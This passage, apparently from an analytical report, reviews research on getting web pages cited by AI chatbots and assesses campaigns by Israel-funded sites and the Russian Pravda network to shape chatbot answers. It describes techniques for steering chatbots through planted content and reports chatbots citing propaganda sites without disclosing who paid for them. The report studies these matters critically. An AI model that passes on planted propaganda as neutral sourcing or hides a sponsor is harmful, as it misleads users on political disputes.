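The increase for quotations, from 19.3% to 27.2%, is a relative gain of 41%. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 GEO studies, says marketers often present this as a promise of a high ranking in ChatGPT. The experiment can't support that promise, because the researchers had already given the model the page.

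Some details would still encourage a publisher like Piro. Adding statistics helped most with queries about law and government, debates and opinions. Pages that Google ranked low gained the most. When the researchers added references to all five pages, the fifth-ranked page's visibility rose by 115.1%, while the first-ranked page's fell by 30.3%. A new website could benefit from this, but only on questions where it already ranked in the top five.

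Martinez points out that the rewriting model also had little to stop it from inventing facts. In one example, it added "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement" to a passage about robots and jobs. Hanover usually attributes its figures to a source, so its reports don't closely resemble pages rewritten this way.

Aggarwal and colleagues repeated the test with 200 examples on Perplexity, but they uploaded the pages as files, so Perplexity didn't have to find them. Adding statistics raised a page's share from 24.1% to 26.2%. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) criticises the lack of confidence intervals in the original study. In its own measurements of OpenAI's SearchGPT, the interval around a website's share of citations was often 5 to 7 percentage points wide. If Perplexity's answers vary about as much, a gain of 2.1 points could be due to chance.

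### Later experiments with page edits

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested most of the same edits on a wider range of material, about 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents. Three of the six subject areas covered products, and the other three covered general web questions, news and debates. The study measured how many places earlier a model cited a page after the edit.

Most edits had no reliable effect. With GPT-4o mini, only three of 54 combinations of edit and subject area showed a statistically significant gain, and all three involved products. No combination showed a significant gain with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

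The debate questions are the most similar to Hanover's, because they come with documents arguing both sides. Adding statistics moved a page down by an average of 0.80 places on these questions. The researchers tested only for improvements, but judging by the spread they report, this drop is too large to be due to chance. Moving an unedited page to the top of the model's input raised it by 1.54 places, a much bigger effect than that of any edit.

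The two studies therefore disagree about whether statistics help. Puerto and colleagues attribute such disagreements to differences in what the studies measured, since a page can fill more of an answer without being cited earlier. This is probably only part of the explanation, because the original study gave extra weight to early sentences and still found a gain. The studies also used different models and documents.

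Puerto and colleagues also tested a summary inspired by llms.txt, which they placed at the start of each page. It helped with retail products and video games, but in the three question-answering areas it moved pages by at most 0.15 places, which was not significant. The model always received the summary, whereas a chatbot would first have to fetch a real llms.txt file like Hanover's, so the experiment didn't test such a file.

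Any advantage also shrank as more competing pages made the same edit. One page can move up the order only if another moves down, so Piro's methods would work less well if other publishers writing about Gaza used them too.

Both experiments left out the search step, and *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) confirms that most GEO research still does. Martinez describes an exception, SAGEO Arena, in which pages competed in a collection of 171,003 documents. Optimising the main text there made a page about 9% less likely to reach the top 20 results and about 6% less likely to be cited.

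An edit can make a page less likely to be cited overall, even if it makes the chatbot more likely to cite the page once a search returns it. Suppose a search returns a page 50% of the time, and the chatbot cites it in 25% of those cases. If an edit raises the citation rate to 30% but lowers the retrieval rate to 40%, the page's overall chance of being cited falls from 12.5% to 12%.

### Why comparing websites can mislead

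For *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) sent the same questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity every day for 90 days through the companies' programming interfaces. They collected 158,099 answers with 468,037 citations. Most of the answers were about home internet service in the United States, and the rest were about business software for architecture, engineering and construction firms.

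In the home internet data, pages with an FAQ block had 18.1% more citations than pages without one. But popular websites use FAQ blocks more, so this difference doesn't prove that the blocks increase citations. In the quarter of websites with the most citations, 43% of pages had an FAQ block, compared with 23% in the quarter with the fewest.

An invented example shows how this misleads. A popular website has 100 pages, 80 with an FAQ, and every page gets ten citations. An obscure website also has 100 pages, 20 with an FAQ, and every page gets two citations. The FAQ makes no difference on either website, but across both, pages with an FAQ average 8.4 citations and pages without one average 3.6. Statisticians call it Simpson's paradox when an effect seen in combined data disappears or reverses within each group.

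Chen and Koudas avoided the problem by comparing pages only with other pages of the same website. Their model has the form

log₂(1 + c) = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + ε

where c is the number of citations a page received in 90 days, α is a baseline for its website, each x is a feature of the page, each β is that feature's effect, and ε is whatever remains. Every website has its own α, so a popular website's high baseline can't pass for the effect of an FAQ.

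The table gives results for the home internet data. For paragraph match, title match, length and headings, it shows the effect of an increase of one standard deviation, a typical difference between pages. For FAQs and summary boxes, it shows the difference between pages that have the feature and pages that don't. Third-party pages are pages that don't belong to an internet provider.

| Feature | All pages | Third-party pages |
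|---|---|---|
| A paragraph closely matches a question | +15.5% | +25.7% |
| The title closely matches a question | +14.1% | +23.6% |
| Summary box | +6.9% | +5.1% |
| Length in words | +0.9% | −3.0% |
| Number of headings | −2.7% | +1.9% |
| FAQ block | −3.4% | −9.2% |

Only the two kinds of match among these features passed all five of the researchers' checks for a reliable effect. The researchers measured match by how similar the text and the questions were in meaning, so a page could match a question without repeating it word for word.

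The benefit of a matching title also depended on the system. Pages with one got 16.8% more citations from Gemini and 4.7% more from Perplexity, but about the same number from ChatGPT (−0.2%). Pages with a matching paragraph got more citations from all three. Tannenbaum (2026), in *From Prompt to Recommendation*, found a similar split using a different measure based on shared words. How closely an organisation's best page matched a question hardly predicted whether GPT would cite the organisation, but was a somewhat better predictor for Gemini.

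The body of Hanover's reports fits these results better than the headlines do. The reports put direct answers under their subheadings, so many of their paragraphs could match a user's question. The FAQ at the end might add a few more matches, but the FAQ format itself doesn't seem to help.

Comparisons over time can mislead in the same way as comparisons between websites. Martinez describes a website whose visits from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold after it optimised some of its pages for AI. Visits to the pages it had not changed also rose, by a factor of 3.5, because more people were using ChatGPT. Any publisher that reports growing AI traffic after a GEO campaign needs a similar comparison with unchanged pages.

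### How much the search explains

To see what happens before a citation, Chen and Koudas sent their home internet questions to the same models again, 13 times each, and recorded the searches and results. ChatGPT consulted an average of 26 pages per question and cited three. All 22,315 pages it cited had appeared in its search results. A page's position in those results also mattered a great deal to whether it was cited.

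| Position in ChatGPT's search results | Share of pages cited |
|---|---|
| 1 | 43.8% |
| 6 to 10 | 12.2% |
| 11 to 20 | 3.5% |

Some pages of a website get many more ChatGPT citations than others. How often a page appeared in the search results, and how often it ranked in the top five, explained 32% of this variation. All the page features together explained 2.8%.

The gap is large but easy to misread. ChatGPT can cite only pages its search returns, which partly explains the strong link between search and citation. Content also affects the search, so a matching paragraph can lead to citations by making the page easier to find. In the smaller business software data, the figures were 30% and 10%, and the difference could have been due to chance.

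Outsiders also don't know what makes a page rank high in ChatGPT's results. How closely a page's meaning matches the query explains only a little of the order. Google's rankings are a poor guide, because 97% of the pages that ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 for the same searches. Pages linked from more websites were cited more often, but mainly by Gemini.

It also helps if the model is already familiar with a website. Chen and Koudas asked the model behind ChatGPT to recommend websites without searching. The websites it named had 1.6 times the odds of being cited compared with other websites at the same position in the search results. Hanover was too new to have this advantage, but new websites can still get citations. In the business software market, the model had little familiarity with most vendors, which depended on search to be found.

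### ChatGPT's own search records

In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the ordinary ChatGPT website, which sends data about its searches to the browser while it answers. They asked 80 questions taken from real conversations with search chatbots, half in English and half in Chinese, ranging from looking up facts to analysis and recommendations. They repeated each question 20 times in the two settings they studied most closely.

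| ChatGPT setting | Search queries per answer | Candidate pages | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1.06 | 18.7 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 1.45 | 23.5 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 11.82 | 73.5 | 7.8 |

The citation figures include supporting pages that users may not see as separate links. The figures for the Thinking setting come from a smaller set of 30 questions, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others.

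In the runs where Jiang and colleagues could see the queries, neither Instant setting ever searched for the user's exact words. This is consistent with the finding that matching titles didn't help in ChatGPT.

The Thinking setting gives a publisher more searches to appear in, but the later ones are narrower. After the first round, more than half of its queries used the "site:" command, which limits a search to a chosen website. A model is unlikely to choose a website it hasn't encountered, so these later searches probably help established publishers more than Hanover.

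ChatGPT also tended to cite pages for which the search returned a longer extract. With GPT-5.5 Instant, 16.9% of the extracts from cited pages had at least 500 characters, compared with 1.9% of those from uncited pages. This might be because self-contained passages are more useful to the model, which would favour Hanover's short sections. But the search system controls how much text it returns, and may return more from pages it already rates as relevant.

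### How much results change between identical runs

ChatGPT can return quite different sources when asked the same question twice. Over 20 runs with GPT-5.5 Instant, Jiang and colleagues counted an average of 132 different candidate pages per question. Of these, 44.5% appeared in only one run, and 7.7% appeared in at least 14.

The average Jaccard similarity between runs was 0.29. This measure divides the number of pages that appear in both runs by the number that appear in at least one, so identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0. If two runs each had 23 candidate pages, a score of 0.29 would mean they shared about ten.

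Websites were more stable than individual pages, averaging 0.40. ChatGPT often returned to the same website but found a different page. This could help a publisher with several reports on one subject, such as Hanover's five on deaths in Gaza. A tester who looked for only one of the five would underestimate how often the website appeared.

The cited pages can vary even more than the candidates. When Chen and Koudas compared two runs from the same day, the similarity was 0.027 for ChatGPT's search queries and 0.15 for the pages it cited. At a similarity of 0.15, two answers that each cited three pages would typically share one page or none.

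Citations also change over time. According to Martinez, one study found that the pages cited in Google's AI Overviews overlapped by only 18% after two months, compared with 45% for Google's ordinary results. Hanover's citations in August 2026 are therefore weak evidence of its visibility later in the year.

A single test can easily miss a page that a chatbot often cites. If a chatbot cites a report in 30% of its answers to a question, one test has a 70% chance of missing it, while eight independent tests have a 6% chance of all missing it (0.7⁸ = 0.058). Martinez suggests seven or eight repetitions as a starting point, based on a study of four AI search systems, and also recommends varying the wording and the date.

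### Experiments with two competing sources

In *What Gets Cited* (2026), Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar of the software company Sprinklr gave six models two versions of a product review that differed in one respect and recorded which version the model cited first. Over 252,000 trials, they swapped the order of the versions and replaced brand and publisher names with invented ones, so that neither order nor familiar names could explain the result.

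All six models were much more likely to cite a source first if it was on topic, came first in the list, gave a price or had a recent date instead of an old one. Evidence for claims, technical details and confident wording also helped in most models. GPT-5.2, for example, would cite a version with supporting evidence before one without it about two times in three. Using clear sections instead of dense paragraphs made no consistent difference.

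Hanover might benefit from its use of evidence and its recent dates. A 2026 date had an advantage over a 2019 date, but a recent date did not reliably beat having no date. Most pages about the war in Gaza are also fairly new. A date from August 2026 would help more against older pages, such as the 2023 article on the "most moral army" slogan.

The experiment can't show how Hanover would do against the 20 or more candidate pages in a real search. It also used invented publisher names, so it didn't measure any advantage a model may give to a familiar newspaper or a UN agency.

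### Being cited and being used

A citation doesn't show how much of a page ended up in the answer. In *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, Zhang, He and Yao (2026) tried to measure this using 602 prompts on subjects such as technology, healthcare, finance and news. Their "influence" score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher if an answer cites a page early and often, or shares much of its wording.

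| System | Citations per prompt | Average influence of a cited page |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 6.88 | 0.27 |
| Google's AI answers | 12.06 | 0.06 |
| Perplexity | 16.35 | 0.06 |

By this measure, ChatGPT cited fewer pages than Perplexity and used each one more. A link in a ChatGPT answer is therefore better evidence that the page influenced the text than a link in a Perplexity answer. Neither proves it, because two pages may contain the same sentence and the score doesn't show which one the model relied on.

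Pages with numbers or statistics had an average influence 62% higher than pages without them, and pages with definitions had an average influence 57% higher than pages without them. Pages in a question-and-answer format scored 5.7% lower than other pages. Hanover's reports contain many numbers but also use the question-and-answer format, so they have one feature associated with higher scores and one associated with lower scores.

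The most influential quarter of pages were also much longer, averaging about 1,900 words compared with 170 in the least influential quarter. A longer page has more text to overlap with an answer, which may inflate its score. Chen and Koudas found no reliable effect of length when comparing pages on the same website, and among pages at the same position in the search results, ChatGPT tended to cite shorter ones. These findings give little reason to think that a 4,500-word report does better than a shorter one with the same answers.

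Zhang and colleagues describe patterns in existing pages and don't claim that adding numbers would give a page more influence. Good explanatory pages may simply contain more numbers.

### Whether a third-party name helps

A government that wants its account in AI answers can publish it on an official website or under a separate name. *Generative Engine Optimization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for using a separate name. It reports that AI search systems had an "overwhelming bias" towards third-party sources, such as reviews and independent publications, over companies' own websites and social media. Google's ordinary results were more balanced.

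Chatbots don't always prefer outside sources to companies' own websites. In Chen and Koudas's later data on home internet, 64% of ChatGPT's citations went to the internet providers' own websites, compared with 17% of Gemini's. The preference seems to depend on the system and the subject.

It is also unclear whether a chatbot would treat Hanover as a third party. That may depend on whether the text it processes includes the funding notice as well as Hanover's name.

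A publisher's name may not influence the model much. In another experiment by Chen and Koudas, showing publishers' names changed the product rankings from ChatGPT's model only 1.3 times as much as repeating the same prompt did, and those from Gemini's model 1.6 times as much. The models that Schuster and colleagues tested did prefer institutional names, but they had to choose between two directly conflicting claims with little other information.

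### Which of several conflicting documents a model believes

Sources give opposite answers to many of Hanover's questions. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied such conflicts using 238 disputed questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame causes cancer. They collected real web pages on both sides, then gave a model one paragraph supporting "yes" and one supporting "no". A paragraph's "win rate" was the share of these pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it.

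The models strongly favoured text that was clearly about the question. A paragraph's win rate rose substantially when the researchers added an opening sentence that repeated the question and said the text was about it. Scientific references and a neutral tone, which people often take as signs of reliability, generally made little difference or lowered the win rate.

This is some of the best evidence for Hanover's question headings, because it concerns which side of a dispute a model takes. If the model receives a heading with the paragraph below it, the heading works much like the added sentence. The references and careful source labels may have less effect on the model than on human readers.

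However, the models that Wan and colleagues used are now old, and they had to answer yes or no from only two paragraphs. A chatbot today can report that sources disagree. But more recent experiments, including those on repeated claims, suggest that models still often judge sources poorly. Schuster and colleagues told Google's Gemma models to consider credibility and repetition, which weakened the models' bias towards repeated claims but didn't remove it.

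For disputed figures, *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) uses a measure that could also work for Hanover's reports. A model reads several estimates, one of which differs from the others, and gives its own. The index is

(ŷ − c) / (a − c)

where ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the outlying estimate and c is the average of the others. If the others average 100, the outlier is 200 and the model answers 125, the index is 0.25, so the outlier has pulled the answer a quarter of the way. A researcher could use this to find out how far Hanover's figures on civilian deaths move an answer, and whether they move it less when the model also sees the funding notice.

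### Commercial questions and political ones

Most of the detailed evidence comes from questions about products and services. Chen and Koudas asked about internet service and business software, Vishwakarma and colleagues used product reviews, and Tannenbaum studied how often chatbots mention brands. A price can determine which review a model cites, but a report on war crimes contains nothing equivalent to a price. News agencies, courts and human rights groups also compete for citations on Gaza, and a chatbot may handle a political dispute more cautiously than a question about broadband providers.

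Whether a chatbot searches may depend on the type of question. In a small sample, Tannenbaum saw ChatGPT run searches for 18 of 23 commercial prompts but only 2 of 55 informational ones (about 4%). Hanover's questions are informational, so a similar rate would leave its reports out of most answers. But Zhang and colleagues recorded a search for 98.6% of their ChatGPT prompts, which were designed to test search. The rate for ordinary questions about Gaza could be almost anywhere between 4% and 98.6%.

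The programming interfaces that researchers use can also behave differently from the public chatbots. Perplexity cited nothing in 96% of the home internet answers that Chen and Koudas collected, yet it averaged 16 citations per prompt in the study by Zhang and colleagues. The first result is therefore weak evidence of how the public version of Perplexity would treat Hanover.

The experiments on debates, news and disputed questions are closer to Hanover's subjects, but they used older models and a set of pages chosen in advance. No study combines political questions, current chatbots, a real search and controlled changes to the pages.

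### Hanover's techniques compared with the evidence

The ratings in the table show whether each technique is likely to get a page more citations or a larger part in the answer. "Supported" means the evidence mostly favours the technique, even if that evidence comes from other subjects.

| Hanover's technique | Rating | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers under question subheadings | Supported | Pages with a closely matching paragraph had 15.5% more citations (Chen and Koudas), and models favoured text clearly about the question (Wan and colleagues) |
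| Questions as headlines | Supported for Gemini and Perplexity, unsupported for ChatGPT | Matching titles went with 16.8%, 4.7% and −0.2% more citations respectively (Chen and Koudas) |
| FAQ sections | Unsupported | No reliable effect within websites (Chen and Koudas), and slightly less influence on answers (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Key findings and summaries | Unsupported | No reliable effect of summary boxes (Chen and Koudas) |
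| Many statistics | Mixed | A larger share of the answer (Aggarwal and colleagues), but later citations on debate questions (Puerto and colleagues) |
| References to sources | Mixed | A larger share of the answer (Aggarwal and colleagues), but little effect on which side a model believed (Wan and colleagues) |
| Recent dates | Supported against old pages only | A date from 2026 beat one from 2019 in product reviews (Vishwakarma and colleagues) |
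| Long reports | Mixed | More influence on answers (Zhang and colleagues), but fewer citations from ChatGPT at an equal search position (Chen and Koudas) |
| Many reports on different questions | Untested, but plausible | Pages got citations mainly for the questions they matched best (Chen and Koudas) |
| A think-tank name | Untested | Publisher names had a small effect on product rankings (Chen and Koudas) |
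| An llms.txt file | Untested | A similar summary on the page gave no significant gain in question answering (Puerto and colleagues) |

Flooding has better indirect support than its rating suggests. Chen and Koudas compared questions for which a page was cited with questions for which the same page wasn't, and the page matched the first question better in 88% of comparisons. A publisher that covers more questions should therefore appear in answers to more of them. But none of the researchers published a hundred reports on a new website and measured the result.

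Writing the reports with AI probably didn't prevent chatbots from citing them. Martinez cites an audit of 19,154 pages that chatbots had cited, in which a detector labelled about 16% as AI-generated. Nobody can tell whether AI writing makes a page more or less likely to be cited without knowing how common AI-generated pages are among all the pages the chatbots could have cited.

Piro could test the disputed techniques on its own website. For example, it could remove the FAQ from a random half of the reports, ask several chatbots the same questions many times, and compare how often they cite each half. An outsider can't change Hanover's pages, and giving a model edited copies would again leave out the chatbot's search for pages.

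## What live chatbots did with Hanover's reports and with similar campaigns

In August 2026, reporters at three news outlets asked chatbots about Hanover's subjects and checked whether the answers linked to the institute. Reporters at two of the outlets found links, and those at the third found none. Two larger campaigns have had more testing, the websites that the American firm Clock Tower X publishes for Israel and the pro-Russian Pravda network. Those tests give a better idea of when chatbots pick up this kind of material.

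### Three tests of Hanover

| Outlet | Published | Question | Cited Hanover | Did not cite it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 14 August | Neutral questions about Gaza, anti-Zionism and antisemitism | ChatGPT, Perplexity | None reported |
| The Jerusalem Post | Between 14 and 21 August | "Is the IDF the most moral army?" | Perplexity | Claude, Gemini, Grok |
| Novara Media | 21 August | "Similar questions", wording not given | None | ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity |

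Perplexity cited Hanover in two of the three tests, and ChatGPT cited it in one of two. Claude was included in two tests and cited Hanover in neither. Grok answered without any sources, so its result doesn't show whether it would favor Hanover over other pages.

Politico almost certainly ran the first set of tests, although Novara Media attributes them to Piro. Madhyamam's *Israel-linked campaign reportedly targets AI narratives on Gaza* and Ajel News' *Israel launches campaign to influence AI responses on Gaza* both name Politico as the tester, and Calcalist credits the finding to Politico's own investigation. Politis refers only to "tests cited by the publication", which fits either reading. Novara Media may have confused the two similar names. If Piro had run the tests, they would be much weaker evidence, because Piro sells this kind of service and could have picked the questions that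 worked.

These articles all describe the same tests, so they count as one piece of evidence. Readers could easily assume that several newsrooms had independently found ChatGPT citing Hanover. Models make the same mistake when they treat copies of a document as independent sources.

Of the three outlets, only the Jerusalem Post gives a question that a reader could repeat exactly. Politis doesn't give the wording or number of Politico's questions, and Novara Media says only that its own were similar.

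### Why the results differ

Chatbots often return different sources when someone repeats a question, so small tests can disagree even if the chatbots haven't changed. If ChatGPT cited Hanover in 20% of its answers on suitable subjects, a reporter who asked ten questions would have an 89% chance of seeing at least one citation (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and a reporter who asked three would have a 51% chance of seeing none (0.8³). At that rate, neither Politico's result for ChatGPT nor Novara's would be surprising.

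The tests are therefore weak evidence of how often chatbots cite Hanover. If each outlet's result for Perplexity counts as an independent trial, two citations in three trials are compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 99%.

The choice of question also affects the result. The Post's question is Hanover's headline without the word "World's". Someone who wants to know how the Israeli military behaves might instead ask whether its soldiers follow the laws of war, and far more pages address that question. Using a publisher's headlines as questions is a sensible way to find out whether a chatbot can cite the site at all, but it tests something close to the publisher's best case and so overstates how often ordinary users would see the site.

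Novara also published a week after Politico. By then several outlets had written about Hanover and quoted its headlines, so a search on one of Hanover's questions could have returned news about the campaign alongside its report, or instead of it. A chatbot that read such an article might have avoided Hanover as a source. A search company could also have lowered the site's rank because of the news, and outsiders may not have noticed.

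Location is another possible reason. Ynet's *Ask ChatGPT about Israel* covers a study by the company Whitebox, which found that ChatGPT's answers about Israel vary with the user's location. Whitebox attributes this to the model's training data, its current searches and the sources considered authoritative in each region, including local news outlets. Politico is American, Novara British and The Jerusalem Post Israeli, so their reporters may have received different search results for the same words. Whitebox is not neutral, since its study also advises Israel on how to influence what AI systems write. But the basic finding is plausible, because ChatGPT can take a user's location into account when it searches.

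Reporters also choose which results to publish, and they have a better story when a chatbot cites the site than when it doesn't. Published tests may therefore exaggerate how often chatbots cite sites like Hanover's. Novara did report its negative result, in an article with a headline about Israel trying to game ChatGPT.

### What a citation leaves open

Politis notes that Politico's results do not prove that the campaign influenced the chatbots' overall outputs. The Post's result doesn't prove this either, although the Post says that Perplexity "relied heavily" on Hanover. The Post doesn't quote Perplexity's answer or count the links, so a reader can't tell whether Perplexity endorsed the slogan, rejected it or described the dispute.

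An answer that relied heavily on Hanover would not necessarily have favoured Israel. Hanover's poll figure of 47% makes belief in the slogan look less common among Israeli Jews than the pollster's own page does, so an answer based on Hanover could have been less flattering to the army on this point.

A tester could learn more by checking chatbots' answers for details that appear only in Hanover's reports. The 47% figure would have worked for a few days, until Responsible Statecraft repeated it in an article about the campaign. After that, a chatbot could have taken it from the article. Results from Hanover's own studies, such as the share of headlines that name Israel, are better to look for as long as news coverage doesn't repeat them. Finding such a detail shows that a chatbot used a page, but not that the page changed its conclusion.

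Measuring a change in the conclusion takes many more answers than any reporter collected. Suppose that Perplexity calls the slogan disputed in 60% of its answers when Hanover is missing from the candidate pages and in 75% when it is present. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

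answers in each group, where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. With 0.60 and 0.75, n is about 150, so the test would need 300 answers to one question. A smaller effect needs many more. If Hanover moved the share by only five points, from 60% to 65%, the formula gives about 1,470 answers per group.

Outsiders can't take Hanover out of Perplexity's search index, but they could save the pages Perplexity links to and give them to a model with and without Hanover's report. This would isolate the report's effect on the answer, though it wouldn't test the search.

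### Clock Tower X

Clock Tower X, a firm in Medina, Ohio, belongs to Brad Parscale, the digital director of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and a campaign manager in 2020. According to YAC News, it signed a contract with Havas Media Germany on 8 September 2025, and Parscale registered the firm as a foreign agent ten days later. The contract calls for websites and content "to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations", which makes chatbots' answers an explicit target, as Piro's filings do not.

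The contract is worth $46.5 million, or 465 times as much as Piro's July order, but much of that pays for work other than influencing chatbots. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* reports that the firm's paid media campaigns must produce at least 50 million impressions a month. Porath adds that the firm also makes content for different audiences and runs campaigns to improve search results.

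Axios counted nine websites in April 2026, while the Washington Examiner describes eleven. Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that the firm has published hundreds of posts since October 2025. One post asserts that most journalists in Gaza had links to terrorist organisations. Another tries to raise doubts about the death of Hind Rajab, a five-year-old Palestinian whom the Israeli military killed in 2024.

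Within days of the first American and Israeli strikes on Iran in late February 2026, the sites also began publishing articles claiming that Iranians had celebrated the attacks, as Sludge's *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran* (2026) documents. Other articles presented the bombing of Iran's Interior Ministry as progress for human rights and linked anti-war protesters to the Chinese Communist Party. These articles take sides much more openly than Hanover's reports, which usually give sources for their figures and avoid taking a position.

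Most of the sites get only a few hundred visitors a month, which Drop Site News treats as a sign that their real audience is chatbots. Low traffic could also mean that the sites failed to attract people. The contract makes Drop Site's explanation more convincing here, but for a site without one, the same traffic would be weak evidence that it was meant for chatbots.

Several outlets have tested whether chatbots use the sites.

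| Tester | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Axios, April 2026 | About Israel and Hamas, in language from one of the sites | ChatGPT cited none of the sites |
| Washington Examiner | Prompts meant to produce a citation | ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude cited none of the sites |
| Drop Site News, July 2026 | Whether closer military cooperation with Israel benefits the US | Perplexity answered "Yes", with one of the sites as its top source |

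Parscale's team told Axios that popular AI systems were incorporating information from the sites, but declined to provide data. Axios's own test used language from the sites, which should have favoured them, but it was only one search, and ChatGPT may have replaced that language with its own queries. The Washington Examiner's failure to get a citation is somewhat stronger evidence, because its reporters were trying to get one and could vary their prompts. The Examiner also reports that Claude uses third-party infrastructure for scraping, so whether Claude cites a site may depend partly on another company's systems.

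Perplexity's answer listed Allyvia, a site that promotes the military relationship between the two countries, as its first source. Drop Site News also saw Microsoft's Copilot cite Parscale's websites. These results show that the sites can reach users, and Allyvia's position suggests that it played more than a marginal role in Perplexity's answer.

The wording of the question may have contributed to this result, though. Drop Site asked whether it is "beneficial" for the US to enhance military cooperation with Israel, and Allyvia has an article about the "benefits" of American support for Israel. A search for benefits tends to find pages that list benefits. Drop Site could have checked this by also asking whether closer cooperation would harm the US. If Perplexity had answered "Yes" to that as well, the wording would have influenced the answer more than the source did.

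Perplexity might have answered "Yes" even without Allyvia, because many American officials hold the same view and have published their reasons. Whether the cooperation is beneficial is partly a question of values, so the answer isn't a factual error. The more serious faults are that Perplexity reduced a long political dispute to one word and listed a site that Israel pays for as its first source.

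Perplexity stands out in the tests of both campaigns. One likely reason is that it cites more pages per answer than ChatGPT, as Zhang and colleagues found, which gives a minor site more chances to be cited. Claude cited neither campaign's sites in the three tests that used ordinary questions and reported its results. But each of those tests was small, and Responsible Statecraft, summarising Drop Site's findings, writes that chatbots other than Copilot and Gemini frequently cite the sites, though it does not name those chatbots.

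### Whether the models learned from the sites

Drop Site News analysed training data as well as citations. Disinformation experts who reviewed its analysis concluded that Parscale's effort was working. Responsible Statecraft makes the stronger claim that many chatbots, particularly Copilot and Gemini, "had been successfully trained" on data from the websites. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Clock Tower X allegedly hired by Israeli government to create 'pro-Israel' content* also refers to "training ChatGPT".

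This is more plausible for Clock Tower X than for Hanover, because Clock Tower X's sites had been online for about nine months by July 2026, long enough for a developer to collect their pages and release a model trained on them.

Showing this takes three steps, however. An investigator first has to find the pages in a collection of web text that developers use, which is feasible because some large collections are public. The investigator then has to show that a particular company kept the pages when it filtered the collection, which is difficult because Google and Microsoft do not publish their full training data. Finally, the investigator has to show that the pages changed the model's answers. This is also difficult, because a few hundred posts are a tiny part of the text about Israel that a model is trained on, and many of their arguments also appear in official statements and newspaper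 columns.

A link in a Copilot answer doesn't prove that the model was trained on the page, because Copilot can find the page through a live search. The model's answers with search turned off would be better evidence, especially about a claim that only Parscale's sites make.

News coverage again makes the evidence look broader than it is. Democracy Now!'s *Trump's Former Campaign Manager Working to Influence How AI Chatbots Talk* (2026), Responsible Statecraft and YAC News all retell Drop Site's findings. In October, YAC News, which discloses that it drafted its article with Claude, wrote of the two Israeli campaigns that "Perplexity, Copilot and ChatGPT have cited the material". This is accurate but easy to misread, because the evidence for Copilot comes from Drop Site's test of Clock Tower X and the evidence for ChatGPT from Politico's test of Hanover.

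### Whether chatbots pass on who paid

Every Clock Tower X site has a notice at the bottom stating that the firm distributes the material "on behalf of the State of Israel". According to YAC News, Perplexity's answer about military cooperation gave no sign of this. A user would have had to open Allyvia and scroll to the bottom of the page to find out.

In a separate test, Drop Site News asked chatbots for the latest news from Paxpoint.org, another of Parscale's sites, to see whether they would disclose who was behind it. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini did. Perplexity and Copilot, the two chatbots that Drop Site saw citing Parscale's sites, did not.

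The good results from the other three may not hold in ordinary use. A question that names a website prompts the chatbot to look into it, and the search may return the site's own notice or news articles about its owner. When someone asks about military cooperation without mentioning Paxpoint or Allyvia, the chatbot has less reason to investigate them.

Press coverage may also have helped. By July 2026, Axios and Sludge had both written about Parscale's network, so a chatbot could have found out who ran Paxpoint without using the site's notice. For a new site, the notice might be the only clue. Hanover was in that position for its first eight days, until Politico wrote about it. Neither Politis nor The Jerusalem Post mentions whether the chatbots that cited Hanover named its funder.

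FARA requires the agent to label its materials, but a chatbot company that summarises them is not the agent and appears to have no duty to repeat the label. A company could choose to add a short note to links from agents' websites. The pages that agents file in the Justice Department's public register usually show which website they come from, so the company could match a list of those websites against its search results. The list would have gaps, since Piro's registration in June gave no web addresses and new sites can appear before their first filing, but it would have covered Hanover from 7 August, a day after the launch.

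Publishers can also make the sponsor harder to miss. *Israel Is Funding AI Chatbot Propaganda* (Thakker, September 2026) describes a newer site, IsraelFact.com, which filings connect to a $1 million Israeli effort. Its disclaimer begins "Israel pays for this site" and adds that its publishers are registered as a foreign agent. This is much plainer than Hanover's notice, which names two companies and an agency that few Americans would recognise. The site's name also hints at its subject and perhaps its viewpoint, and readers can see the name under a chatbot's answer even when they can't see the disclaimer.

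IsraelFact resembles Hanover in other ways. It published at least 119 articles in a month, each with a question as its headline. Some questions are narrow, such as "Can Uncultivated Palestinian Farmland Be Expropriated?" Few other pages are likely to answer that one directly, so IsraelFact may face less competition there than Hanover does on war crimes. The $1 million equals the total of Piro's two work orders, but this does not establish that the same company is responsible.

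A researcher could use these sites to measure how often chatbots pass on a disclosure of government funding. They would ask many ordinary questions, keep the answers that cite a government-funded site, and count how many mention the government. Comparing IsraelFact with Hanover would give some idea of whether chatbots pass on a plainly worded disclosure more often, although the sites also differ in other ways.

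### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, which has no connection to the newspaper of that name, is far larger than either Israeli campaign. Lawfare describes about 150 websites that publish tens of thousands of articles a week. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, put the network's output at more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, or almost 10,000 a day. Hanover averaged 14 a day in its first nine days.

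In March 2025 NewsGuard published an audit of ten leading chatbots, including those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Perplexity. It found that they repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Some answers linked directly to Pravda articles. Lawfare reproduces one example, in which the French company Mistral's chatbot cited the network for a false story about a Ukrainian interpreter who had fled to Bulgaria.

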